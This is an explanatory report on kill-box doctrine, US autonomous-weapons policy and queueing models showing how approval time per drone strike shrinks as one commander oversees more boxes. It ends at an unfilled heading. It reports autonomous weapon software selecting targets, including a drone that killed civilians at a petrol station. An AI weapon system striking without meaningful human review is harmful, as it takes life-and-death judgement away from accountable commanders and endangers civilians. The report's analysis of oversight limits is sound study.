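# Time pressure on commanders who approve strikes by autonomous weapons in several kill boxes

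## Kill boxes, autonomous weapons and what a commander approves

A kill box is a block of ground and airspace in which aircraft, and sometimes artillery, may attack ground targets without further coordination with the headquarters that set it up. The idea dates from the Cold War, and US forces used it in the Gulf War of 1991 and the invasion of Iraq in 2003. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A simple example is an armed drone that can search an area for tanks and attack them.

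Kill boxes suit autonomous weapons because they already limit where and when a drone searches. A force may still want a human to approve each strike. If drones search several kill boxes at once and send all their requests to one commander, the requests can arrive faster than the commander can examine them, leaving only seconds for each approval. How much this matters depends on what the commander still has to judge once a box is open.

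### What makes up a kill box

Whoever sets up a kill box fixes its outline on the ground, its height, when it opens and closes, and the kinds of fire it permits. The outline normally follows a map grid, but it can also follow a river or a ridge, or form a circle around a point (Neuenswander, Bielinski and Smith, *Kill Box Update*, 2008). The box needs a set height because shells and aircraft share the same airspace, and set times because ground with no friendly soldiers at dawn may have some by noon. Friendly troops stay out of an open box unless a no-fire area inside it covers them.

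A kill box's colour indicates which fires are permitted in it. In a blue kill box, aircraft may attack ground targets without checking again with the headquarters that established the box. A purple kill box also allows artillery and rocket fire in the same space, so planners usually add an altitude restriction for the aircraft and a maximum height for the shells. Component commanders (the heads of the land, air or naval forces under a joint commander) have the authority to establish a kill box, and they consult the other commands it affects.

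US doctrine now bases kill boxes on the Global Area Reference System, a worldwide grid of cells measuring 30 by 30 minutes of arc. Each cell divides into four quadrants of 15 by 15 minutes, and each quadrant into nine "keypads" of 5 by 5 minutes. Cells get narrower towards the poles. At the latitude of Baghdad, a full cell is about 56 kilometres by 46. A keypad, the smallest standard unit, is about 9 kilometres by 8 there and can hold several villages and the roads between them.

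### From the 1970s to the 2022 doctrine

According to *Kill Box Update 2022* (Fillman and DeFore, 2022), the kill box began in the late 1970s, when planners in South Korea and West Germany laid a grid over the map so that they could quickly coordinate bombers, fighters, attack helicopters and artillery. In 1991 US and allied aircraft hunted Iraqi ground forces in squares of 30 minutes of arc beyond the fire support coordination line, which separates the ground commander's close fight from the area where aircraft can attack more freely. Air Force crews known as killer scouts passed on target information and kept the aircraft in each box out of one another's way.

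For the 2003 invasion of Iraq, air planners labelled every such square in the theatre a kill box and divided each into nine smaller ones, 10 nautical miles on a side. While a box was "open", the land forces kept their artillery fire below an agreed altitude. When it was not open, anyone could use it for any purpose, which made the term vague. Controllers came to use kill boxes simply to refer to locations, and might send an aircraft to one to refuel. Neuenswander and colleagues list the complaints that followed the war, including that nobody should send an aircraft to a kill box except to kill something. Some officers also thought the name too barbaric, but the experts who wrote the doctrine kept it.

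The first joint manual, published in 2005, made the kill box a fire support coordination measure, a rule about who may fire where. It also introduced the two colours and used a separate grid for navigation. The 2009 edition moved the boxes onto the Global Area Reference System and added a kill box coordinator.

Software then held the doctrine back for more than a decade. The program that produces the US airspace control order, the official plan of who uses which piece of sky, still ran on a 2004 message format that had no code for a kill box. As a result, Fillman and DeFore found, units could not carry out many instructions in the 2014 and 2018 manuals on the systems they had. A joint test in 2021 produced a workaround and a recommendation that every kill box appear on the airspace control order. In the opening phase of past wars, that order may have changed up to 12 times a day. The test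 also confirmed that staffs at every level still have to track by hand which boxes are open and to what. So the headquarters that would handle strike approvals in several boxes already has to do this tracking for each one. The resulting manual, the Air Land Sea Application Center's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Kill Box Planning and Employment* (2022), has restricted distribution.

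### Open boxes and the checks that remain

Opening a kill box lets forces attack inside it without further coordination with each other. It does not make everything inside a permitted target, although the name can suggest that it does. Outside a kill box, a pilot who spots a column of vehicles may have to find out whether friendly troops are nearby, whether artillery is about to fire through the same airspace, and whether the responsible headquarters agrees to an attack. Inside an open box, the commands have settled these questions beforehand, so the pilot can act at once.

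Anyone who fires into an open kill box must still positively identify the target, which means being reasonably certain that it is a lawful military target. They must also assess the likely harm to civilians, respect the commander's target priorities, and follow the rules of engagement, the orders that state when and against whom the force may fire. Opening the box does not make any of this quicker, nor does it show whether a particular truck carries rockets or food.

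This division of labour works well with crewed aircraft. Each crew does the checks in its own box, using its own sensors and view of the ground. Four crews in four boxes can make their judgements at the same time, so a hard case in one box does not slow down the other three. Higher commanders sometimes reserve certain targets for themselves, but the crews do much of the looking and judging. A commander who opens another box normally sends another crew to do the checks there.

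Autonomous weapons under per-strike approval break that link. Each drone carries its own camera and software, so the search is still spread over all the boxes, but a single approver, either the commander or someone acting with the commander's authority, judges every proposed target. Kill box doctrine was developed for crews, and it saves time by assuming that somebody competent is looking at each target. If the crews are removed and the doctrine stays the same, one person has to make, one at a time, the checks that several crews made in parallel.

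### What US policy means by an autonomous weapon

The main US policy on these weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It applies to armed systems but not to mines, unguided munitions or cyber tools. Its glossary defines an autonomous weapon system as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without ...". A subtype, the operator-supervised autonomous weapon, lets operators stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.

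Under the definition, the software of a semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify possible targets, bring them to an operator's attention, rank the selected targets and time the shot, as long as the operator keeps control over the decision to select. A drone that proposes a tank as a target and waits for approval therefore counts as semi-autonomous while it works in that mode, even if it could also select and attack targets without an operator. The definition doesn't specify how long the decision must take, so the weapon is in the same class whether the operator approves the target after ten minutes of study or after three seconds.

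The glossary is stricter about what an operator can select at once. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a model of tank does not. A commander selects a target by approving an attack on a column that a scout has already found, but leaves the selection to the weapon by approving attacks on "any tank in this box until noon".

These distinctions determine which weapons need senior review. Under the directive, three top officials must approve a system before formal development, and three must approve it before fielding. Purely semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, but a weapon that can also operate autonomously, such as a drone with a switch between "ask first" and "engage", is not. Supervised weapons that defend a base, ship or vehicle by engaging materiel targets such as incoming missiles are also exempt. A drone that hunts vehicles in a kill box needs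 the review even if a person supervises it.

The Department first issued the directive in 2012 and last revised it, so far as is publicly known, in January 2023. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the secretary of war (the new title of the secretary of defense) 90 days, until 3 September, to update it and ordered a review every year after that. Three weeks after the deadline, *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) still described the existing review process as in force, and by early December there was no public report of a new text. A new version may exist unnoticed, but the 2023 definitions are still the ones to use.

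The argument over the update directly concerns the commander who approves strikes. Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the secretary a week after the memorandum to ask what safeguards would apply if a quick revision curtailed the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgement over the use of force. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for a wider definition, under which software that fuses sensor feeds and selects targets would itself count as a weapon system. That proposal has some merit for kill boxes, because the program that sorts requests from several boxes can shape the outcome as much as any one drone.

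Other governments define autonomous weapons differently. In March, the Congressional Research Service (2026) noted that international forums had no agreed definition. States settled on basic elements of one in September, according to Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* China's 2018 definition was the narrowest of the well-known ones. It covered only weapons that nobody can stop once they have started, as Cherry and Johnson note in *Maintaining Command and Control (C2) of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. None of the drones discussed here would meet that definition.

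### Three ways to approve a strike

Under per-strike approval, a human must approve each engagement. Under supervised autonomy, the weapon engages unless a human stops it. Under box authorisation, the commander decides beforehand that weapons may engage stated kinds of target in a kill box for a stated period, and nobody approves the individual strikes.

When the human is too busy to respond, per-strike approval results in a missed target, because the weapon can't strike until the request is approved. Under supervised autonomy, the strike goes ahead unless the human intervenes, so an unanswered warning may lead to a strike that a human would have stopped.

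| Arrangement | Who selects the individual target | If the human does not respond | Class in Directive 3000.09 | Common label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-strike approval | The approver, from the software's proposals | No strike | Semi-autonomous | Human in the loop |
| Supervised autonomy | The weapon's software | The strike goes ahead | Operator-supervised autonomous | Human on the loop |
| Box authorisation | The weapon's software, within the stated target types, area and time | The strike goes ahead, since no request goes out | Autonomous | Often "human out of the loop" |

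The arrangements can overlap. A commander might authorise a box in advance and still keep someone at a screen with a stop button. A case in Ukraine resembles box authorisation, with a single site in place of a box. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. According to a *New York Times* investigation relayed by Outlook India, human operators directed the drone to the station and its software then chose what to hit, apparently a set of propane tanks.

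The "loop" labels are common but ambiguous. Cherry and Johnson use them in the usual way: with a human in the loop, the machine does a task and waits for a person; with a human on the loop, it acts while a person watches and can intervene; with a human out of the loop, it acts without reporting back. In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College monograph, Deveraux (2026) objects that a human is always in the loop somewhere, since people design the weapon, give it a mission and choose where and when to launch it. Deveraux argues that the judgement that counts can take place in planning, before launch, which is in essence the case for box authorisation. The objection is fair, but it doesn't settle whether anybody looked at a particular target before the weapon hit it.

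Official US thinking seems to be moving toward greater autonomy. A Bloomberg report, published by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, describes a revision of the joint targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026. The revision's chapter on the future describes a shift from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Both statements can be true, because the chapter is about the future and the official was describing the present.

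### The commander and the operator

In most units, "the human in the loop" is at least two people, an operator and a commander. The operator sits at a console, steers or supervises the drones, and watches the video. The commander holds the authority to use force and might see only what the operator and the software pass on. Directive 3000.09 imposes the same duty of care on those who authorise the use of a weapon, direct its use or operate it. It otherwise gives little guidance on how to use such weapons in the field, as Deveraux complains, and sets no limit on how many requests one person may handle.

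An approver can get a strike wrong without any autonomous weapon being involved. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, recalls leading a US Army Ranger platoon in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan in August 2009, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. Snipers with powerful scopes reported movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, they hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos does not attribute the mistake to haste. The reports all agreed and came from skilled, trusted people, and Ramos, at a distance from them, had no independent view with which to catch the error. A commander who relies on drones also has to judge from a distance, and has more than one place to think about.

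### Four open boxes

In a hypothetical example, a commander in a command post has four blue kill boxes open from 06:00 to 10:00. Each box covers a single keypad of the grid and has an operator at a console. Four armed drones search each box, sixteen in all. Their software compares the camera image with a list of target types: tanks, rocket launchers and air defence vehicles.

When the software finds a match, the drone circles and sends an approval request. The operator for that box glances over the request and passes it to the commander, whose screen shows a still image, a proposed label, a position and a countdown. The countdown shows the estimated strike window, which is the time from the request until a strike is no longer possible or useful. A launcher that has just fired may drive off within minutes. A tank on the road to a village leaves less time, because the estimate of civilian harm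 changes once it is among the houses. The drone's battery can also run out. When the countdown reaches zero, the request disappears.

At 07:30 the first request comes in from the northern box, with four minutes left to decide. It shows a launcher under some trees. The commander asks the operator to bring the drone round for a second angle and to find out whether anyone lives in the farmhouse next to the trees, then waits for the answer. While the drone is still turning, a request arrives from the eastern box, and then one from the southern box with fifty seconds left.

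## How each added kill box cuts the time for an approval

Within a few minutes, the commander in the example has three requests open and has answered none of them. Forces have reasons not to solve this by giving each box its own approver, mainly that drones are now much easier to get than trained people.

### Why one commander gets several boxes

Small attack drones are cheap to buy, but even the smallest can need up to six people to control and maintain it, according to The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*. For older, larger drones the number can reach 150 to 200, counting the maintenance, pilot and targeting crews, according to Richard Drake's *One Operator, Many Platforms*, a commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI. Training one operator takes three to four weeks, which becomes a serious burden when a force buys drones by the thousand. Drake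 therefore wants one person to supervise many drones. Software would fly them and keep them apart, which would save a lot of piloting, but the operator would set their tasks and still authorise engagements, and so would still have most of the judging to do.

Armies are already working on ways for fewer people to supervise more robots and drones. George Mason University's *The new art of herding robots* describes a project, funded with just under $1 million from the US Army, to let one or two people manage hundreds of robots. Chip.pl's *Trzy cele zwalczone jednocześnie po raz pierwszy w historii* (2026) reports a Pentagon test with live warheads in which one soldier supervised three small drones as they struck three separate targets at the same time. A Ukrainian system called Pasika is closer to the four-box example. Its drones fly themselves to an area and circle there until an operator tells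 them which targets to strike. Michael Carey, president of the American Society for AI, writes in the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026) that operators in Ukraine report more engagements than they can meaningfully review, and that the country is moving towards fewer operators with more aircraft each.

A force can use fewer operators without having fewer people who approve strikes. If the four operators in the example each had the authority to approve strikes in their own box, most of the problem would go away. Deveraux warns against keeping the authority to release autonomous weapons at needlessly high levels, because that would turn a tactical tool into a strategic one. Deveraux suggests giving it to a division or joint task force for the most controversial weapons, those that operate deep in enemy territory, and to a brigade or even a battalion for others. The warning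 doesn't show that forces now keep the authority too high, but the temptation to do so is easy to understand when the weapon is new and a mistake could end up on the news.

In one of Deveraux's scenarios, a headquarters planning a coordinated attack has too few people and aircraft to cover every place where enemy rocket launchers and command posts might be, so it sends autonomous weapons to some of them. The weapons in this scenario need no further approval. If the force required a human to approve each strike, the requests from all those areas would go to the same headquarters.

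Senior commanders are also used to making decisions with advisers present. General Mike Murray, then head of the US Army's Futures Command, told Breaking Defense that throughout his career he had made life-and-death decisions around a mapboard with key staff officers and always a lawyer. He warned that in a highly automated war there would not be 30 seconds for such a discussion.

### The approver as a queue

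People can work on only one demanding problem at a time, so a second has to wait. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) therefore models a person in charge of several drones as the single server in a queue, like the only cashier in a shop. The same model fits the approver, and its two main inputs are how often requests arrive and how long each review takes.

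Suppose that each box sends a request every two minutes on average and that a careful review takes 20 seconds. Both numbers are assumptions, chosen because they are plausible and easy to work with. With four drones to a box, each drone would propose a target about once every eight minutes. Twenty seconds is somewhat short for a careful review. The review of the launcher next to the farmhouse had already taken longer than that before the drone finished its turn.

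With one box, the approver is busy for 20 seconds out of every 120, a utilisation of 17%. Each further box adds another 20 seconds, so utilisation reaches 67% with four boxes, 83% with five and 100% with six. With six boxes, the approver has no time to answer a question from a superior or look at the wider map. Mitchell and colleagues cite earlier research that put an operator's limit at about 70%, which four boxes nearly reach.

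Beyond six boxes, the approver can keep up only by spending less time on each request. The most time available is 120 seconds divided by the number of boxes, which gives 10 seconds with 12 boxes and 5 seconds with 24. Even these limits are too generous, because they assume that each new request arrives just as the approver finishes the last one. When requests arrive at random, an approver who takes the full time for each one falls further behind. To hold the average wait to 40 seconds, reviews would have to take about 8 seconds with 12 boxes and 4.5 seconds with 24.

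Doubling the drones in each kill box could add requests in a similar way to adding boxes, and so could changing the software to report weaker matches.

### Waiting and the strike window

At 67% utilisation, the approver is free a third of the time, but some requests still have to wait because they arrive unevenly. Two may arrive five seconds apart, followed by a minute and a half with none. The second request has to wait while the approver handles the first, and the idle time afterwards doesn't shorten that wait.

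The standard single-server formula, which MIT OpenCourseWare's *M/M/1 Queue* derives, gives the size of the effect. It assumes that requests arrive at random and that review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones. If ρ is the utilisation and s the average review time, the average wait before a review starts is

W = s × ρ / (1 − ρ)

As utilisation approaches 100%, the bottom of the fraction approaches zero and the wait rises sharply. Adding a second kill box lengthens the average wait by 6 seconds, while adding a fifth lengthens it by a minute.

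How long a request can wait depends on its strike window, which has to cover the wait, the review and the weapon's flight to the target. Some windows close because the target moves, and others because of the force's own plans. Cummings and Mitchell's *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* gives the example of a drone with a very narrow slot in which to drop its weapon, because friendly forces may be in the area at all other times. A kill box's closing time has a similar effect. When a box closes at 10:00, the window of every request still pending in it closes too.

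Suppose the window is one minute and the flight time is negligible. A 20-second review then leaves 40 seconds for waiting. In Real Statistics' *M/M/1 Queueing Model*, the share of requests that wait longer than t seconds is ρ × e^(−(1 − ρ)t/s), which gives the last column of the table.

| Open boxes | Utilisation | Average wait before review | Requests that wait more than 40 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
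| 1 | 17% | 4 seconds | 3% |
| 2 | 33% | 10 seconds | 9% |
| 3 | 50% | 20 seconds | 18% |
| 4 | 67% | 40 seconds | 34% |
| 5 | 83% | 100 seconds | 60% |
| 6 | 100% | Grows without limit | Approaches 100% |

With four boxes, the approver can attend to a third of requests at once, while another third wait too long. The last column is somewhat too high, because it is calculated as if every request stayed in line until the approver reached it. In the example, a request disappears when its countdown ends, which shortens the line for the rest. After this correction, the share of requests that expire without a review would be about 15% with four boxes and about 20% with five.

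The exponential assumption is also crude. *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* (2021), which uses a similar model for people who remotely supervise self-driving cars, acknowledges that the assumption can be unrealistic because service rarely takes zero time. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a more general formula for people who review AI output. It multiplies the wait by (1 + c²)/2, where c is the standard deviation of the review time divided by its average. If every review took exactly 20 seconds, c would be zero and all the waits in the table would halve. If nine requests in ten took 10 seconds and the tenth, a launcher beside a farmhouse, took 110, the average would still be 20 seconds, but the wait with four boxes would rise from 40 seconds to 65. One hard case can use up the windows of several easy ones, so an approver who takes proper care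 over it has less time for the others.

A queue model also assumes that the approver notices each request as it arrives. Mitchell and colleagues tested 12 people who each supervised four simulated drones on a mission against air defences, in two half-hour sessions. Operators who didn't realise that a drone needed them caused 63% of the drones' waiting time in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. Queueing caused only 5% and 11%. These shares probably don't apply to strike approvals, because a request with a countdown on the approver's screen is harder to overlook than a drone circling over the wrong target. Still, the results suggest that the waits in the table could be too short.

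The operators in that experiment could try to extend a window by asking for a later strike time. The designers assumed that earlier requests were more likely to be granted, with a chance of about 12% at one minute's notice and 86% at 15 minutes' notice. That seems realistic for a planned strike, but a drone that comes across a moving launcher can't give 15 minutes' notice.

### What it costs to move between boxes

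The basic model treats the four boxes as one box with four times the traffic. In *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision*, the result likewise depends on the total number of cars needing help, and not directly on the number of motorway on-ramps. Ignoring the number of places is wrong when a person has to understand each one.

When a request comes in from a different box, the approver has to recall where the friendly troops are, which villages lie nearby, what fires the box permits and when it closes. Mitchell and colleagues use "switching cost" for the time an operator needs to rebuild a mental picture of a new problem before starting to solve it. They did not measure this time separately, so ten seconds is another assumption, and it may be low for a box the size of a keypad with several villages in it.

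With four equally busy boxes, three out of four requests come from a different box than the request before. If each switch adds 10 seconds, the average request takes 27.5 seconds, while a new one still arrives every 30. The switches raise utilisation from 67% to 92% and the average wait, by the formula that Bartolucci and Vivo use, from 40 seconds to nearly four minutes. With five boxes, the average request takes 28 seconds and a new one arrives every 24, so utilisation passes 100% and the approver can't keep up. Under the same assumptions, three separate boxes take as much of the approver's time as a single box with the traffic of four.

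An approver can save some of this time by clearing all the requests from one box before turning to the next. Requests from the other boxes then wait longer, and those with short windows expire. This method works best for targets with long windows, such as parked vehicles or a bridge.

### Bursts

The assumption that requests arrive at random is fairly optimistic, because it treats each request as unrelated to the others. In a battle, requests often have the same cause. An armoured attack on a wide front may cross into four boxes within a few minutes, and the drones in all four will then find tanks at about the same time.

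Suppose such an attack produces 12 requests at once, three from each box, and no more arrive for 24 minutes. Average traffic is the same as for one quiet box, and utilisation is again 17%. But the approver can start only three of the 12 reviews within 40 seconds: the first immediately, the second after 20 seconds and the third just at the limit. The other nine requests expire, which is three quarters of the total, compared with 3% when the same number arrived at random. An approver who switches to a new box after each review starts only two in time. One who stays in the first box reviews all three of its requests, but every request from the other three boxes expires.

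Average utilisation is therefore a poor guide to whether one approver is enough. In the experiment by Mitchell and colleagues, most of the queueing time in the worst condition came from a few large queues late in the session, when several difficult changes of plan arrived at once. Planners for driverless taxis have a similar problem. *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019) calculates how many remote operators a fleet needs, in proportion to the size of a batch of requests, to keep the chance of running short at one in a thousand. A headquarters that staffed for the largest attack it expected would leave approvers idle for most of the day, which is hard to justify when people are scarce.

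Commanders also want the drones most during bursts of requests. A Ukrainian operator told The Straits Times that Pasika had been highly effective against massed Russian assaults that might have been too fast to stop with individual drones. An enemy could also create a burst on purpose with cheap decoys. Each decoy that looks enough like a tank to trigger a request takes 20 seconds of the approver's time, whether or not anyone fires at it.

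### Letting requests lapse, hurrying or approving in batches

Once requests arrive faster than one person can carefully review them, the approver can let some lapse, spend less time on each, or approve several together.

Letting requests lapse protects the quality of the remaining reviews. If requests drop out after 40 seconds, an approver who still spends 20 seconds on each review would lose about 25% of them with six boxes and 52% with 12. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for institutions that must review a growing flow of AI output, states the general rule that when capacity is fixed and the backlog has to stay bounded, the share of demand admitted must fall as demand grows. An approver with time for six boxes' worth of requests can review at most half of those from 12 boxes and a quarter of those from 24. A separate lane for urgent requests doesn't avoid this, because the lane has its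 own capacity limit and a second queue forms in front of it.

Someone or something then has to determine which requests lapse. If the approver takes them in order of arrival, those with the shortest windows lapse first, and those may be for the launchers that matter most. Software could help by holding back requests that have no chance of a review in time. *Cooperative Queuing Policies for Effective Human-Multi-Robot Interaction* (2018) studies a similar approach with boats that monitor water quality, in which each boat either joins the operator's queue or withholds its request. In a kill box, that would spare the approver's attention, but the software would also determine which targets a human ever sees. Holding requests back may make sense even when the approver is free. *Channels, Remote Estimation and Queueing Systems With A Utilization-Dependent Component* (2019) surveys models in which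 a person's working speed depends on how busy they have recently been. In these models, the most productive policy gives the person a new task only when their recent utilisation is below a threshold.

Overloaded operators find it hard to give up a task. Participants in the four-drone experiment often kept asking for a later strike time until the last moment, while other drones needed them. Those who became overloaded either gave up on one drone or tried to keep all four going. One operator who gave up on a drone left it circling for over seven minutes, and it missed its three remaining targets, but he or she did well with most of the other drones. Another operator, who tried to keep all four going, left two circling for minutes, sent one through a threat area and missed targets with others. That operator's results improved dramatically after abandoning one drone. Two people in a simulation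 don't prove much, but their results suggest that a commander with too many kill boxes might do better to close one deliberately than to half-watch them all.

Letting a request lapse is also risky, because the launcher that nobody looked at may fire on friendly soldiers ten minutes later. The commander would then have to explain why a drone had it in view and did nothing, which makes hurrying attractive. Bartolucci and Vivo show that hurrying can even be the rational response to a long queue, because every second spent on one item delays all the others. In their model, a reviewer with a congested queue lets more low- and medium-risk items through unchecked and also spends less time on the risky ones.

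In a simple model, the chance of missing an error falls exponentially with review time, down to a floor set by errors that no review would reveal. As an invented example, suppose that every five seconds of review catches half of the remaining detectable errors. A 20-second review then misses one in 16 of them, a 10-second review one in four, and a 5-second review half. If going from six boxes to 24 cuts each review from 20 seconds to five, the approver misses eight times the share of detectable errors under these assumptions. Four times as many requests also come in, so if errors are equally common in them, the number of detectable errors missed rises about 32-fold.

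In the office work that Bartolucci and Vivo have in mind, the team that missed an error often has to handle the resulting complaint or repair, so a hasty reviewer eventually bears some of the consequences. Most of the harm from a mistaken strike falls on the people it hits. The approver may face an investigation weeks later, but sees the queue while deciding.

Approving targets in a batch can be sensible. If a drone finds a column of 12 tanks on an empty road, one decision about the column is better than 12 hurried ones, and Directive 3000.09 already lets an operator select a particular formation as one target. But collecting separate requests into a batch uses up part of their strike windows. With four boxes and a request every 30 seconds, the first request in a batch of three waits a minute on average for the third to arrive, which is already too long. With 12 boxes it waits only 20 seconds,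 so batching becomes practical just when the approver has the least time to examine each batch. If a batch contains a launcher in the north, a truck in the east and a tank near a village in the south, the approver still has to make three separate judgements. To refuse only the tank, the approver has to split the batch while the countdowns continue.

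## How many weapons or vehicles one person can supervise

Unlike a queue model, which starts from the requests that reach the approver, research on teams of robots usually starts from the machines. A person gives a robot instructions, leaves it to work, and comes back when it needs help. The longer each robot can work alone and the shorter each visit, the more robots one person can supervise.

### Fan-out

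Fan-out (FO) is the number of robots that one person can effectively control. The formula, originally meant for robots on the ground, uses two times. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long a person needs to bring it back up. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, write the formula as

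FO = NT / IT + 1

If a robot can work alone for four minutes and then needs one minute of attention, a person can help four other robots before the first needs attention again. The fan-out is 4 / 1 + 1 = 5.

In the kill box example, each drone sends a request about once every eight minutes and a review takes 20 seconds. That leaves 460 seconds of neglect time, so the fan-out is 460 / 20 + 1 = 24 drones, or six boxes of four. The approver's utilisation also reached 100% at six boxes. The formula gives the same limit because it leaves out the time drones spend waiting for a review.

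The result also depends on what counts as acceptable performance. If the operator takes a minute to respond, a drone photographing a bridge loses a little battery charge, but an armed drone with a one-minute strike window loses its target. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, note that the limit varies so widely with the task, the interface and the swarm's behaviour that a universal number is impractical. Researchers still use fan-out, for example in *FleetScape* (2026), a study of a mixed-reality table for supervising fleets of drones.

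### Adding the time a drone waits

Cummings and Mitchell's correction adds waiting time (WT) to the bottom of the fraction:

FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

A drone that needs help waits either because the operator is dealing with another drone or because the operator has not realised that it needs help. In the second case the operator has lost situation awareness, which consists of perceiving what is present, understanding what it means and foreseeing what will happen next. Operators can lose it when they have too much work, or when they have so little that they become bored.

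Even without any lapses of awareness, the correction roughly halves the limit in the example. With three boxes and 12 drones, the average wait in the queue is 20 seconds, and the formula gives 460 / 40 + 1 = 12.5 drones. With a fourth box, the wait rises to 40 seconds and the formula gives fewer than nine drones, but 16 are in the air. The limit is therefore about 12 drones. If the approver also took an average of 20 seconds to notice each request, the limit would be nine.

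Cummings and Mitchell measured these waits in the four-drone simulation described earlier. The 12 participants were students and military personnel, nine of them serving or trainee officers. Nine had flown aircraft, but none had operated drones in service. After 90 to 120 minutes of training, each participant had to get four drones to their targets on time, change the plan when something unexpected happened, and answer questions from a simulated superior. The easier session had seven events that required a new plan, and the harder session had 13.

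Each participant used one of four versions of the planning software, with only three people per version. The most basic version listed targets and times in a table, and the second showed them on a coloured timeline. The third also warned of busy periods ahead and recommended changes to the schedule. The fourth, a form of supervised autonomy, armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

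Waits caused by lost awareness averaged 264 seconds, with a standard deviation of 240 seconds. Handling a problem once the operator had turned to it averaged 82 seconds, and waiting in the queue averaged 35 seconds. When Cummings and Mitchell put the waits from the harder session into the formula, the predicted capacity fell by 36% to 67%, depending on the software, with the smallest drop for the version that fired by itself. Operators who only had to step in for exceptions still sometimes failed to notice when they should.

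Participants who used the version with recommendations fixated on removing every predicted busy period from the schedule and lost track of the drones. Cummings and Mitchell concluded that these participants were not effectively controlling even their four drones. Software that sorts approval requests could have the same effect if the approver starts managing the list instead of looking at the targets.

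These reductions would cut the 24 drones in the uncorrected example to about 15 or eight. That is close to the earlier estimates of 12 and nine, but three people per version is too few to trust the percentages, and Cummings and Mitchell warn against applying the results to other tasks. The experiment also measured lost time, not mistaken strikes. The mission plan had already assigned targets to the drones, so the operators did not have to identify the targets from a camera image.

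### From four drones to sixteen missiles

Other simulations give limits between one vehicle and 12. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) compares nine experimental conditions from earlier studies, including one on air traffic control, and sorts them by how much the software did. Software handled the basic flying in all nine. They differed mainly in who planned the routes and who made the mission decisions, such as which target to attack. The table shows seven of the nine.

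| What the person supervised | Routes | Mission decisions | Most vehicles per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small drones, without further help | Operator | Operator | 1 |
| Small drones, with an autopilot | Software proposes, operator approves | Operator | 2 |
| Drones with varying levels of automation | Operator approves or can veto | Software proposes, operator approves | 4 |
| Combat drones | Software proposes, operator approves | Software proposes, operator approves | 4 |
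| Combat drones attacking air defences | Software proposes, operator approves | Software offers options or one proposal | 5 |
| Munitions that search a wide area | Software | Operator approves or can veto | 8 |
| Tomahawk cruise missiles | Software | Software proposes, operator approves | 12 |

Operators could supervise about four or five vehicles when software only helped with routes and they had to approve mission decisions. They could supervise eight or more only when the software could do at least part of the work without prior approval. Operators in the Tomahawk study handled the most vehicles, even though they still had to approve new targets. They never had to think about the missiles' navigation. An approval requirement therefore does not by itself limit one person to four or five weapons, and much depends on the person's other tasks.

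Supervised autonomy, in which operators can only veto the software's proposals, did not always do better than requiring their approval. In one set of experiments with up to four drones, operators who had to approve proposals performed better and had better situation awareness. With four drones, there may have been enough time to approve every proposal.

The comparison is approximate because Cummings, Bruni and colleagues assigned the levels of automation afterwards, to studies that had other purposes, and most of those studies relied on expert observers to judge whether performance was acceptable. A person may also keep up with the vehicles without making good decisions. In the experiment behind the fourth row, operators got used to accepting the drones' proposals, which were usually correct, and as a result more objects that were not targets were hit. In another estimate for combat drones,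 which took account of missed targets and delays as well as fuel, the best number per operator was two to four, and performance was clearly worse beyond about five.

The Tomahawk study, by Cummings and Guerlain (2007), tested 42 US Navy personnel, considerably more than the four-drone experiment. Each participant watched 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight and redirected them to targets that had to be hit quickly, while doing secondary tasks of varying difficulty. With 16 missiles, situation awareness and all three objective measures of performance were significantly worse. Air traffic controllers show a similar decline when they manage 17 aircraft instead of 10 or 11.

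The drones in the four open kill boxes also number sixteen, but the count is a poor basis for comparison. A missile already in flight needs an operator only to change its target, and it can't circle while somebody takes a second look. Decisions per minute are a better basis, and utilisation comes closer to measuring them.

### The 70% threshold

Cummings and Guerlain found that operators performed significantly worse once they were busy for more than about 70% of the time, or 42 seconds in every minute. They suggested that planners could use this figure to decide how many people a system needs. In the kill box example, the approver would reach this level with about 17 drones, one more than the four boxes hold.

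The threshold is useful as a warning, but staying below it doesn't show that a person is supervising well. Utilisation measures the time a person spends on tasks. In the four-drone simulation, an operator who overlooked a drone in trouble was by definition not working on anything, so the worst lapses lowered utilisation. A headquarters that monitored only how busy its approvers were could mistake a person who had lost track of a box for one with time to spare. Cummings and Mitchell also call utilisation a gross measure because it does not separate kinds of work. For example, it counts forty seconds spent on one farmhouse the same as four ten-second glances at tanks.

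### One commander and about 100 robots

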